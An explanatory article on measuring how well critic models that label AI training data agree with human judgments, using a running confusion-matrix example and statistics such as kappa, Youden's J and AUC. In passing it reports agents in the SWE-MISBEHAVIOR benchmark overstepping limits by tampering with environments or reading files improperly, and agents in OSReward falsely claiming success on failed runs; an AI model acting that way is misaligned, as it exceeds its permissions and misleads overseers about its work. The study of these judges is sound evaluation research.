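# Measuring the accuracy of critic models that label training data against human judgments

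## Critic models that label data for training

A critic model is a machine-learning model that labels, scores or ranks outputs, and developers use its labels to train another model. Most critics today are language models, which produce text a fragment at a time, and they mostly label text from other language models, such as answers to questions, summaries and computer code. Training a language model means adjusting its numerical parameters to make some outputs more probable and others less, so someone or something has to decide which outputs to favor. People used to make most of these decisions, and a critic makes them in their place. Developers usually justify trusting a critic by showing that its labels match human ones on some sample. The human judgment used for comparison is called the reference label, and the model that learns from the critic is called the policy.

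Developers use critics because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, which took labellers thousands of hours. The training run then took 1 million rounds, according to OpenAI's account of the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. In each round a model scored one summary, so it produced about fifteen times as many scores as the labellers had made comparisons.

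The price gap between human and AI labels has widened. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a preference label costs $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a human, excluding the cost of training annotators. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision, Lambert (2025) puts the cost as of 2026 at less than a cent for a label from a leading model and $1 or more for a human one, sometimes above $10 per prompt. Lambert also gives a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias, so a model's errors are more likely than people's to lean in the same direction.

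### Three ways a critic's labels enter training

Filtering is the simplest use of a critic. A model generates more data than needed, the critic marks each item, and the developer trains on what is left. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* (West, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021) used GPT-3 to write 6.46 million short statements of everyday cause and effect, such as that a person needs to have taken typing lessons before learning to type fast. Human raters accepted 78.5% of a sample. The team then gathered human verdicts on 10,000 statements and used most of them to train a classifier, which they called a critic. Discarding the fifth of the statements with the lowest critic scores raised human acceptance of the rest to 88.4%, and keeping only the top 38% raised it to 96.4%. Filtering also improved the models trained on the data. Raters accepted 78.4% of the output from a model trained on the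 unfiltered statements and 87.5% from one trained on the top 38%.

Rejection sampling is a common variant of filtering. The policy generates perhaps ten to thirty answers to each prompt, a critic ranks them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy (trains it further) on the top-ranked answers.

A critic can also choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, as in Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. Lambert describes how a language model receives a prompt, two answers marked A and B, and some written principles, and returns the letter of the answer that is of higher quality and closer to the principles. The developer usually then trains a reward model, a critic that gives any single answer a numerical score, to score each chosen answer above the rejected one. This pipeline has two critics in sequence, and the reward model learns whatever mistakes the preference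 labeller made. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs.

In the remaining use the critic's score is the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and score. Lambert's example is a thermostat that at first switches a heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and after many attempts it settles on a sensible rule, such as "on below 70°F". The rule is the policy, and learning consists of changing the rule so that rewarded actions become more frequent. For a language model, the action is usually a whole answer. The model answers a prompt, the answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable; then the loop repeats with fresh answers. Developers usually subtract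 a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the critic's score, π and π₀ the probabilities that the current and the starting model assign to the answer, and β the strength of the penalty.

A thermometer settles whether the room is warm enough. No such instrument exists for a good summary or a sound piece of legal advice, so a critic supplies r. It may return one overall number, or it may grade the answer against a rubric, a list of criteria often written for that particular prompt. One prompt that Lambert reproduces asks for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, and its rubric requires exactly five distinct artifacts, each from a different culture and period. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the plainest way to turn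 a rubric into a reward: for each of m criteria the critic returns v = 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and the reward is the share passed,

s(x, y) = (1/m) · Σ v(x, y, cᵢ)

If all criteria count equally, an answer that passes six of eight scores 0.75. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the general form, in which each criterion has its own weight, so a missing safety warning can lower the score more than clumsy style does. Each pass or fail is itself a label that a person can check.

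### Neighbouring meanings of the word

"Critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. Actor-critic methods train two networks together, a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). The value function estimates how much reward is still to come from a partly finished output, and the algorithm uses that estimate as a baseline for telling whether an answer did better or worse than expected. Stiennon and colleagues used both a reward model and a value function. The value function was a separate network of the same size as the reward model and started from the reward model's parameters, but it was trained to predict the reward that the policy would go on to receive. Human labels play no direct part in checking a value function, which can predict a reward model's scores perfectly even when the reward model is bad.

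Other models write critiques for people to read. OpenAI proposed in 2020 to give people tools that help them evaluate outputs faster and more accurately, and a model that points out the flaws in an answer is one such tool. The person still chooses the label, so the relevant measure is whether the critiques improve the person's labels.

Judges, which are made by prompting a general language model with instructions or a rubric, don't count as critics here when developers use them only to score a finished model. The same judge can both score answers during training and grade the finished model. In an experiment in *Rubricon* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored a smaller model's answers throughout that model's training on 1,204 health prompts, then graded the trained model on 500 other prompts against rubrics written by experts. It counted as a critic only during training, when a wrong grade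 can change the model rather than just misstate how good it is.

### From reward models to rubric graders

Reinforcement learning from human comparisons predates its use on language. Lambert treats the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues as the main reference. In that work, people compared short clips of a program playing Atari games, and a model learned to predict the reward from their choices. Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to summaries. Labellers picked the better of two summaries, a reward model learned to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning then trained a policy to score highly on the reward model. They also compared the reward model's agreement with labellers to labellers' agreement with one another, an early example of a comparison that later developers relied on. On news articles, which were not in its training data, their larger reward model agreed with labellers'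 preferences 66.5% of the time, and labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

In that system, people still made every comparison the reward model learned from. Constitutional AI used a language model to make many of the comparisons, and its 2022 paper named the practice reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Prompted judges spread soon afterwards. A widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models, instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, ignore the order and length of the two answers, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. These judges began as a way to evaluate chat models, and according to Lambert, many developers then started using them instead of reward models to create preference data.

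Rubric graders came from a different line of work. By early 2025, developers had found that reinforcement learning works very well where a program can check the answer exactly, as with math problems or code with tests. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) describes how the approach then spread to fields such as finance and law, where no exact check exists and rubrics and judges supply the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which much of the later work cites, has a language model write a rubric for each question from a reference answer, sorting the criteria into essential facts, important reasoning, optional extras and common pitfalls. These graders can be cheap to run. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), on 402 prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each, the judge cost roughly $12 for 50 training steps.

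The literature review in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a continuing move from fixed rubrics to rubrics that models generate for each prompt. Some systems also revise these rubrics as the policy changes. Shan and Shao see a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object, a set of criteria fixed before or after the prompt is known. When models both write and apply the criteria, people may have no direct role in either step, and comparison with human labels becomes the main evidence that the scores measure what the developer intends.

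### A running example

Suppose a critic labels 10,000 answers, each as acceptable or unacceptable, and suppose that people would accept 2,000 of them. The base rate, the share of answers that are acceptable according to the reference labels, is then 20%. (The rate depends heavily on the task. For the raw statements that West and colleagues generated it was 78.5%; 20% suits a harder task, where most attempts fail.)

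Two numbers describe the critic. Its sensitivity is 0.90, meaning that it accepts 90% of the answers that people would accept. Its specificity is 0.85, meaning that it rejects 85% of the answers that people would reject. Applying the first rate to the 2,000 acceptable answers and the second to the 8,000 unacceptable ones gives four counts, which statisticians arrange in a table called a confusion matrix:

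| | People would accept | People would reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic accepts | 1,800 true positives | 1,200 false positives | 3,000 |
| Critic rejects | 200 false negatives | 6,800 true negatives | 7,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

A positive is any answer the critic accepts. A false positive is an unacceptable answer that the critic accepts, and a false negative is an acceptable answer that it rejects. If the critic is used as a filter, the 3,000 accepted answers become the training set, including 1,200 unacceptable ones. If the critic instead supplies a reward of 1 or 0, those 1,200 answers receive a reward of 1.

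Filling in this table exactly requires a human label for each of the 10,000 answers, and a developer who had those labels would not need the critic. In practice, developers estimate the two rates from a calibration set, a smaller sample that has both the critic's labels and reference labels.

### From agreement to trust

A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), identifies two key questions about AI labels: how well they match human judgment, and how their bias affects what the trained model learns. The developer in the example reports only that its critic matches people on 86 of every 100 answers, which partly answers the first question. This figure alone doesn't show that the trained model can be trusted, though readers are apt to conclude that it does. That conclusion depends on the answers to both questions, and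 inferring it from the critic's agreement with people requires four premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The human labels are the right standard. The people who gave the reference labels were judging the quality that the developer wants the policy to have, and they judged it well.
2. The reported figure describes the errors that matter. If the 1,200 false positives are what would spoil the training, the figure has to reflect them and not only the 8,600 answers that the critic labelled as people would.
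3. The sample is large enough and resembles what the critic will label. In reinforcement learning this includes answers that do not exist yet, because the policy will write them only as it changes.
4. The remaining errors do little harm in training. The policy comes out about as good as it would have been with human labels throughout, or at least good enough for its purpose.

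## Accuracy, agreement beyond chance and the direction of error

The critic in the running example has an accuracy of 86%, meaning that it matches people's judgments on 86% of answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) complain in *Reliability without Validity* that developers still rely heavily on such figures to validate judges. People would reject 8,000 of the 10,000 answers, so a critic that rejected every answer would be 80% accurate but useless. Accuracy also combines false positives and false negatives, so it doesn't show that 1,200 of this critic's 1,400 mistakes are false positives.

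Other measures combine the four counts in the confusion matrix differently. In the table, TP and FP are the true and false positives, TN and FN are the true and false negatives, and N is the total. For now, the human labels count as correct, although people often disagree with one another.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / N | How often does the critic give the human label? | 0.86 |
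| Sensitivity (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of acceptable answers does the critic accept? | 0.90 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | What share of unacceptable answers does it reject? | 0.85 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of the answers it accepts are acceptable? | 0.60 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | Are precision and sensitivity both high? | 0.72 |
| Youden index (J) | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | How far apart are its acceptance rates for good and bad answers? | 0.75 |

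Sensitivity and precision are easy to confuse because both have the 1,800 true positives as their numerator. Sensitivity divides them by the 2,000 answers that people would accept, and precision divides them by the 3,000 that the critic accepts. When the critic is used as a filter, precision is the share of the resulting training set that people would accept. Here it is only 60%, even though the critic is 86% accurate.

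F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, an average that stays low if either is low. It leaves out the true negatives, so its value depends on which label the developer calls positive. If "unacceptable" were the positive label, the same counts would give an F1 of 0.91 instead of 0.72. Swapping the labels doesn't change J or balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.875 here and always equals (J + 1)/2.

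Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper from Meta, argue that developers should choose judges by J or balanced accuracy. Their reasoning starts from the use of a judge to compare models. If a share x of a model's answers is acceptable, the judge will accept a share

y = sensitivity · x + (1 − specificity) · (1 − x)

so a true difference Δx between two models shows up as Δy = J · Δx. With the critic in the example, a model that goes from 20% to 30% acceptable answers appears to go from 30% to 37.5%, and three quarters of the real gain survives. (J plays a similar role when the labels train a model.) Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

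A developer who filters training data has a different aim from one who compares models, and this can change which judge is better. In one of the paper's own worked cases, 200 of 1,000 responses are positive. Judge A finds 50 of these and wrongly flags 20 others, while judge B finds 40 and flags nothing wrongly. J is 0.225 for A and 0.20 for B, so A is the better judge for comparing models. But if the positives were acceptable answers and the developer planned to train on whatever the judge accepted, many developers would prefer B, which would supply 40 good examples and no bad ones, to A, which would supply 50 good ones and 20 bad ones.

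### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both labellers assigned labels at random while keeping their overall rates. In the example, people accept 20% of answers and the critic accepts 30%. By chance they would both accept 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of answers and both reject 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, so pₑ is 0.62. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.63, which means the observed agreement is 63% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A critic that rejected everything would have a kappa of 0.

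Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of labellers, with missing labels and with graded scores, where a gap of three points can count for more than a gap of one. This makes it useful when several people label overlapping parts of a sample. For two labellers and unordered labels, alpha and kappa are nearly equal, although Norman and colleagues write that they coincide. They differ because kappa uses each labeller's own acceptance rate to calculate chance agreement, while alpha pools the two rates. In the example, kappa is 0.632 and alpha is 0.627.

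Agreement coefficients can also measure how consistently a critic judges the same items on repeated runs, but a highly consistent critic can still repeat the same mistake. Two of the 21 judges in the same study, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts each time, with a reliability of at least 0.95. Yet both chose the answer in one particular position at least 12 percentage points more often than an even split.

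Kappa is usually well below raw agreement, and part of the gap can come from how researchers compute the two. On MT-Bench, a test of chat models, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.511. Across all 21 judges the gap averaged 38.6 percentage points. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can't explain all of it. An agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.511 only if chance agreement is about 0.69, but the three possible labels on MT-Bench (A, B or a tie) are roughly balanced, which would make it about 0.33. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them, so the two numbers probably cover different sets of comparisons. On RewardBench, where every comparison has a winner, the gap averaged only about 10 points.

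Collot and colleagues reject kappa and alpha for choosing judges, arguing that these coefficients treat both labellers alike and that correcting for chance has no purpose when one set of labels is the truth. Their argument is reasonable, but a developer who has only a kappa can still learn something from it, since a critic can't raise its kappa above zero by always giving the more common label.

### How the base rate moves the numbers

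Suppose the same critic, with the same sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.85, labels answers to easier or harder prompts. Several of the measures change although the critic doesn't:

| | 2% acceptable | 20% acceptable | 50% acceptable | 80% acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from always giving the commoner label | 98% | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the critic | 85% | 86% | 88% | 89% |
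| Precision | 11% | 60% | 86% | 96% |
| F1 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| J | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Precision changes the most. At a base rate of 80%, only 2,000 of the 10,000 answers are unacceptable, so the critic has few chances to produce a false positive, and only 300 of the 7,500 answers it accepts are false positives. At 2%, it accepts 1,470 unacceptable answers and 180 acceptable ones. If a developer measures precision on an easy sample and then filters a hard one, the training set will contain a much larger share of unacceptable answers than the developer expected.

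Kappa moves for a less obvious reason. If b is the base rate and a is the share of answers the critic accepts, some algebra turns the definition into

κ = 2b(1 − b) · J / [b(1 − a) + (1 − b)a]

The factor b(1 − b) is largest when half the answers are acceptable, and there kappa equals J. As either label becomes rare, the factor shrinks towards zero and kappa usually falls too. Base rates of 20% and 80% give the same numerator, 0.24. The denominators differ slightly because the critic's acceptance rate is closer to the human rate on the easier set (75% against 80%) than on the harder one (30% against 20%). Kappa is therefore 0.69 on the easier set and 0.63 on the harder one.

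Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa a paradox. When one label covers more than 60% of cases, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends replacing kappa with AC1, a coefficient less sensitive to this imbalance. Papers on judges sometimes cite the paradox to explain away poor results. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash served as a judge. Its kappa with human judgments was 0.85 for improper file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rarer violations, tampering with the system environment and exhausting its resources. The paper attributes these low values mainly to the rarity of the violations, since a few disagreements can then lower kappa sharply even when raw agreement is high.

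The formula gives kappa the same sign as J, so a kappa below zero means that the judge flagged a smaller share of real violations than of clean runs. If people flag ten of 1,000 runs and the judge flags ten different ones, they agree on 98% of runs and kappa is −0.01, but the judge has missed every violation. With so few real violations in the sample, this could happen by chance, but the high raw agreement still gives no reason to trust the judge on violations.

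*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a similar example, in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, both saying yes for 52 and no for one. Their kappa was only 0.18. When the agreed verdicts were changed to 27 yes and 26 no, kappa rose to 0.77, although agreement was still 88%. In the original case, the examiners agreed on a "no" once and disagreed seven times, so there was little evidence that they could recognise a "no".

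Because kappa depends on the base rate, verbal labels for it mean little. The most common scheme, by the statisticians Landis and Koch, calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and its inventors said plainly that the bands were arbitrary, as *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* sets it beside a stricter scheme by McHugh, in which 0.60 to 0.79 is only "moderate". Papers about language models are no more consistent:

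- *AdversaBench* (2026) calls 0.6 to 0.8 moderate.
- Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, describe a kappa of 0.62 as substantial.
- Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, put the threshold for substantial agreement at 0.70, so their own 0.67 falls short.

The example critic's agreement falls from "substantial" to "slight" on the Landis and Koch scale when the base rate drops from 20% to 2%.

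J stays at 0.75 in every column only because the table uses the same sensitivity and specificity throughout. In practice both can change when the answers change, because harder prompts may lead to errors that are both more frequent and harder to spot.

### Graded scores and adjustable thresholds

Many critics return a score instead of a verdict, and developers often report how well its ordering matches the human one. Spearman's rank correlation is the usual measure. If n answers have no tied scores and d is the difference between an answer's rank according to people and its rank according to the critic, then

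ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Spearman's ρ is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If a critic ranks five answers in the same order as people but swaps the last two, the squared rank differences (Σd²) sum to 2 and ρ is 0.9.

Rank correlation doesn't measure whether scores are too high or too low overall. A critic that gives every answer exactly two points too many still has a correlation of 1. This does no harm when the developer keeps the top-ranked answer to each prompt, but a filter that keeps everything above 7 out of 10 would let in answers that deserve a 6. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, doesn't detect this error either. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 180 short answers to science questions, each against a ten-item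 checklist. The model's totals correlated with the reference totals at 0.921 but were 0.46 items too high on average.

A correlation also depends on whether researchers compute it over single outputs or over each model's average. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had three strong judges score the output of 32 models. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99, but their scores for single outputs correlated at only 0.72, because averaging over many outputs cancelled much of the disagreement. These figures compare judges with one another, but comparisons with human scores can show the same gap. Training uses scores for single outputs, so the correlation over single outputs is the relevant one.

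A score becomes a verdict once the developer picks a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and also raises the false positive rate, and plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, or AUC, has a simple meaning:

AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻)

where s⁺ is the critic's score for a randomly chosen acceptable answer and s⁻ its score for a randomly chosen unacceptable one. AUC is therefore the chance that the critic scores the better answer higher, counting ties as half. A useless critic gets 0.5. A critic that can only accept or reject has an AUC equal to its balanced accuracy, which is 0.875 in the running example.

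AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which some papers report instead, does. AUC is a good way to compare critics before anyone has set a threshold, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Collot and colleagues advise setting the threshold where J is highest, which may again be the wrong choice for training data. Suppose a stricter threshold lowered the example critic's sensitivity to 0.70 and raised its specificity to 0.97. J would fall from 0.75 to 0.67, but precision would rise from 60% to 85%, with 240 bad answers in the training set instead of 1,200. The developer would lose 400 good answers, which matters little if the policy can easily generate more.

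### Which way critics err

The simplest measure of direction is pass-rate drift, the share of items the critic accepts minus the share that people accept. It is positive for a lenient critic and negative for a strict one. The example critic accepts 30% of items where people accept 20%, so its drift is +10 points. Drift also depends on the base rate. On the easier set, where 80% of answers are acceptable, the same critic accepts 75%, so its drift is −5 points. At a base rate of 60%, the critic would appear balanced because its false positives and false negatives would cancel out.

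Leung and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers used drift along with F1, kappa and both error rates to test judges that check citations. They produced a long report on 25 topics, from penguins to cryptocurrency regulation, and planted errors in about 60% of its claims. Eight judges then decided whether the source in each of 624 claim-source pairs was relevant and whether it supported the claim. One altered claim says that a Taylor series is a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the source is relevant but doesn't support the claim. Six language models first voted on the reference labels, then a human reviewer checked them all and settled the 378 on which the models had split.

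On relevance, GPT-5-mini had the highest F1, 0.908, with a kappa of 0.636. On factual support, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest F1, 0.750, with a kappa of 0.701. The relevance result has the higher F1 but the lower kappa because the base rates are so different: 79.3% of the sources were relevant, and 18.4% supported their claims. A judge that accepted every citation would have an F1 of 0.885 on relevance and 0.31 on factual support, with a kappa of zero on both. Six of the eight judges had an F1 below 0.885 on relevance, but all eight had a kappa well above zero.

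Judges with similar F1 scores also erred in opposite directions. On factual support, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.671 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.649. The published rates imply that people accepted about 115 citations, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted about 165, of which about 71 were unsupported. GPT-OSS-120B accepted about 73, of which about 12 were unsupported, but it rejected 47% of the supported ones. If these judges supplied rewards, GPT-5.4-mini would reward far more unsupported citations, and GPT-OSS-120B would leave nearly half of the supported ones unrewarded.

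All eight judges accepted fewer sources than people did on relevance, while three accepted more on factual support. Leung and colleagues describe this as strictness on relevance, but some of the difference may arise because most of the sources were good. A judge that wrongly rejects a fixed share of good items and wrongly accepts a fixed share of bad ones tends to accept too few overall when most items are good.

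The best-known evidence of leniency is *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged all of the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, mostly because it suggested something incorrect. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

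Accuracy hides this almost completely. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would be 91% accurate on such data, slightly below the 92.5% available from accepting everything, and its J would be 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception among the 14, accepting 83.8% of the valid feedback and catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback. Those rates imply an accuracy of about 82% and a J of 0.37. Kappa is about 0.24 for the lenient judge and 0.22 for Gemini, which doesn't establish which is better. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, warn that on unbalanced data the worse of two classifiers can get the higher kappa. Whether the lenient judge is the worse one depends on how much harm a false positive does, which in training can be a great deal.

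Adding more judges helped less than one might expect. A majority vote of the 14 caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and every judge accepted more than a quarter of it, so the models made many of the same mistakes. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback.

This study covers one task, and its judges are no longer the strongest available. Newer studies find milder leniency on other tasks. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, and wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one for the strongest judges. The judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so a failed run that ended with a claim of success often passed. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60–65% of the errors made by its three best small-model judges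 were acceptances of wrong answers. Ratios like these also depend on the mix of good and bad items. The example critic makes six times as many false positives as false negatives at a base rate of 20%, but less than half as many at 80%. Separate error rates for good and bad outputs are more informative. *OSReward* plots these too, and most of its judges accept successful runs more reliably than they catch failed ones.

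Some judges are clearly strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, found that a judge and human graders agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge wrongly rejected 10.8% of the answers, often because they were correct but underspecified, and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 97%. Its raw agreement was slightly lower than that of the lenient judge of student feedback (88% against 91%), but as a filter for training data it would let through about 3% of the bad answers instead of 75%.

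### Reading a matrix with three labels

With more than two labels, "lenient" and "strict" no longer describe every mistake, and the full matrix becomes more useful. Rao and Callison-Burch published one in an audit of BibTeX entries, the structured records that researchers use for citations. They asked three language models with web search to produce entries for 931 papers, and a program checked most of the fields by exact matching. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite judged the fields that the program couldn't settle. It sorted them into fabricated (no real source), partly correct, and substituted (copied from a different paper or version). A person then labelled 521 of these fields independently:

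| | Person: fabricated | Person: partly correct | Person: substituted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: fabricated | 98 | 44 | 16 | 158 |
| Judge: partly correct | 1 | 252 | 12 | 265 |
| Judge: substituted | 13 | 16 | 69 | 98 |
| Total | 112 | 312 | 97 | 521 |

The judge and the person agreed on 419 fields (80.4%), which are on the diagonal. Chance agreement, which now sums over three labels, is 0.40, so kappa is 0.67. Each column gives the judge's sensitivity for that label. The judge identified 88% of the fabricated fields, 81% of the partly correct ones and 71% of the substituted ones. Each row gives the judge's precision. The person agreed on 95% of the fields it labelled partly correct, but on only 62% of those it labelled fabricated.

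The largest error is almost entirely one-sided. The judge called 44 fields fabricated that the person called partly correct, and the reverse happened once. Rao and Callison-Burch trace most of these cases to the entry type, such as "article" or "misc". The judge treated any mismatch in that field as a fabrication, while the person treated related types as partly correct. This disagreement occurred for 37 of the 39 entry types in the sample. Rewriting the judge's instructions might remove it, since the judge and the person were applying different rules.

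Their second explanation fits the matrix less well. They attribute 29 disagreements about DOIs, the permanent identifiers of papers, to fields that the judge called substituted and the person called partly correct. The matrix contains only 16 such cases across all fields, so at least 13 of the DOI disagreements must be of some other kind. Leaving out entry types and DOIs raises kappa to 0.84, but that figure covers only the seven remaining kinds of field, and the authors chose what to exclude after seeing where the judge failed.

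The results for single fields again show that higher agreement does not always mean higher kappa. The judge and the person agreed on 96.8% of titles, with a kappa of 0.54, and on 81.5% of page numbers, with a kappa of 0.67.

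## What counts as the human judgment

The measures described so far treat the human label as correct, but in many studies that label is one person's opinion. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, compared their citation judge with a single reader, and another reader might have been as strict as the judge about entry types. Before a developer trusts a figure for agreement with people, it helps to know who those people were, how their opinions were combined into one label, and how often they agreed with one another.

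### Kinds of reference label

| Reference label | How developers get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's label | A single person labels each item | It includes that person's slips and habits |
| Majority vote | Several people label each item separately, and the commonest label wins | A 3–2 vote looks the same as a 5–0 vote |
| Adjudicated label | People label separately, then discuss their differences or let another person settle them | The more persuasive person may win, and the final labels are no longer independent |
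| Average score | Several people score each item, and the developer takes the mean | Scores of 1 and 5 average to a 3 that nobody gave |
| Expert's or author's label | Someone with special knowledge, or an author of the study, labels each item | Experts differ too, and an author may hope for a particular result |

These kinds overlap, since an expert can also be the only annotator. They can also produce different labels for the same answer. Suppose five people score an answer about drug doses 5, 4, 4, 2 and 2, and the pass mark is 4. A critic that accepts the answer is right by majority vote but wrong by the average score of 3.4. If one of the low scores came from a pharmacist who noticed an outdated dose, the critic is also wrong by the expert's label, and probably by the label the group would reach after the pharmacist explained the problem.

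Scoring the same critic labels against different reference labels can show how much the choice of reference matters. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, has two sets of reference labels for some of its proposals. One set comes from reviews at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where reviewers see the finished paper. The other comes from experts who saw only the proposal, as the models do. The benchmark scores the same predictions against each set, and again on only the proposals where the two sets agree. Any difference between the first two scores comes from the reference labels, because the predictions are identical.

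### Agreement between people

Developers often compare a critic's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. In the comparison by Stiennon and colleagues, both figures were about 67%. This doesn't show that the reward model had almost reached a ceiling, because it is arithmetically possible for a critic to agree with people more often than they agree with each other.

Suppose that every item has a correct label, that each person gives it with probability p, and that people make their mistakes independently. A critic gives the correct label with probability q. On a yes-or-no question, two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

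agreement between two people = p² + (1 − p)²

agreement between the critic and one person = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.8, people agree 68% of the time, close to the figure for Stiennon's labellers. The other comparisons come out as follows:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two people | 68% |
| A critic as accurate as one person, against one person | 68% |
| The same critic, against the majority vote of three people | 74% |
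| A perfect critic, against one person | 80% |
| A perfect critic, against the majority vote of three people | 90% |

If people label correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a perfect critic agrees with a person 80% of the time, because the two disagree only when the person is wrong. Two people agree less often because either can be wrong. A reward model that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is therefore about as good as one more labeller and can still improve.

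In the table, a critic that is no better than one person matches the majority vote 74% of the time, which makes it appear to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. This gain arises only because a vote of three cancels some individual mistakes. A fair comparison would score a fourth person against the same vote, and that person would also match it 74% of the time. Scoring one of the three voters instead would be unfair to the critic, because each voter helps decide the result and would match it 84% of the time.

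Averaged scores have the same effect. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) studied whether chatbots give different advice to people with different Chilean names. One judge scored how technical each answer was, and another scored how helpful it was. To validate the judges, the researchers collected three human scores for each of 198 answers and averaged them. The judges' correlations with the average were 0.569 for technicality and 0.431 for helpfulness, while pairs of annotators correlated at 0.342 and 0.148. Abeliuk and colleagues suggest that averaging is the likely reason for the gap.

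A standard formula from test theory shows how much averaging could explain. If single annotators correlate at r, then one more annotator of the same quality should correlate with the average of k others at about

r · √(k / [1 + (k − 1)r])

For three annotators this gives 0.46 for technicality and 0.23 for helpfulness. Averaging therefore accounts for about half of the gap on technicality and about a quarter on helpfulness. The judges may also have been less erratic than single annotators, but the comparison also favored them because, for each quality, the study reports whichever model correlated best with the human scores. Choosing a model this way tends to overstate how good it is.

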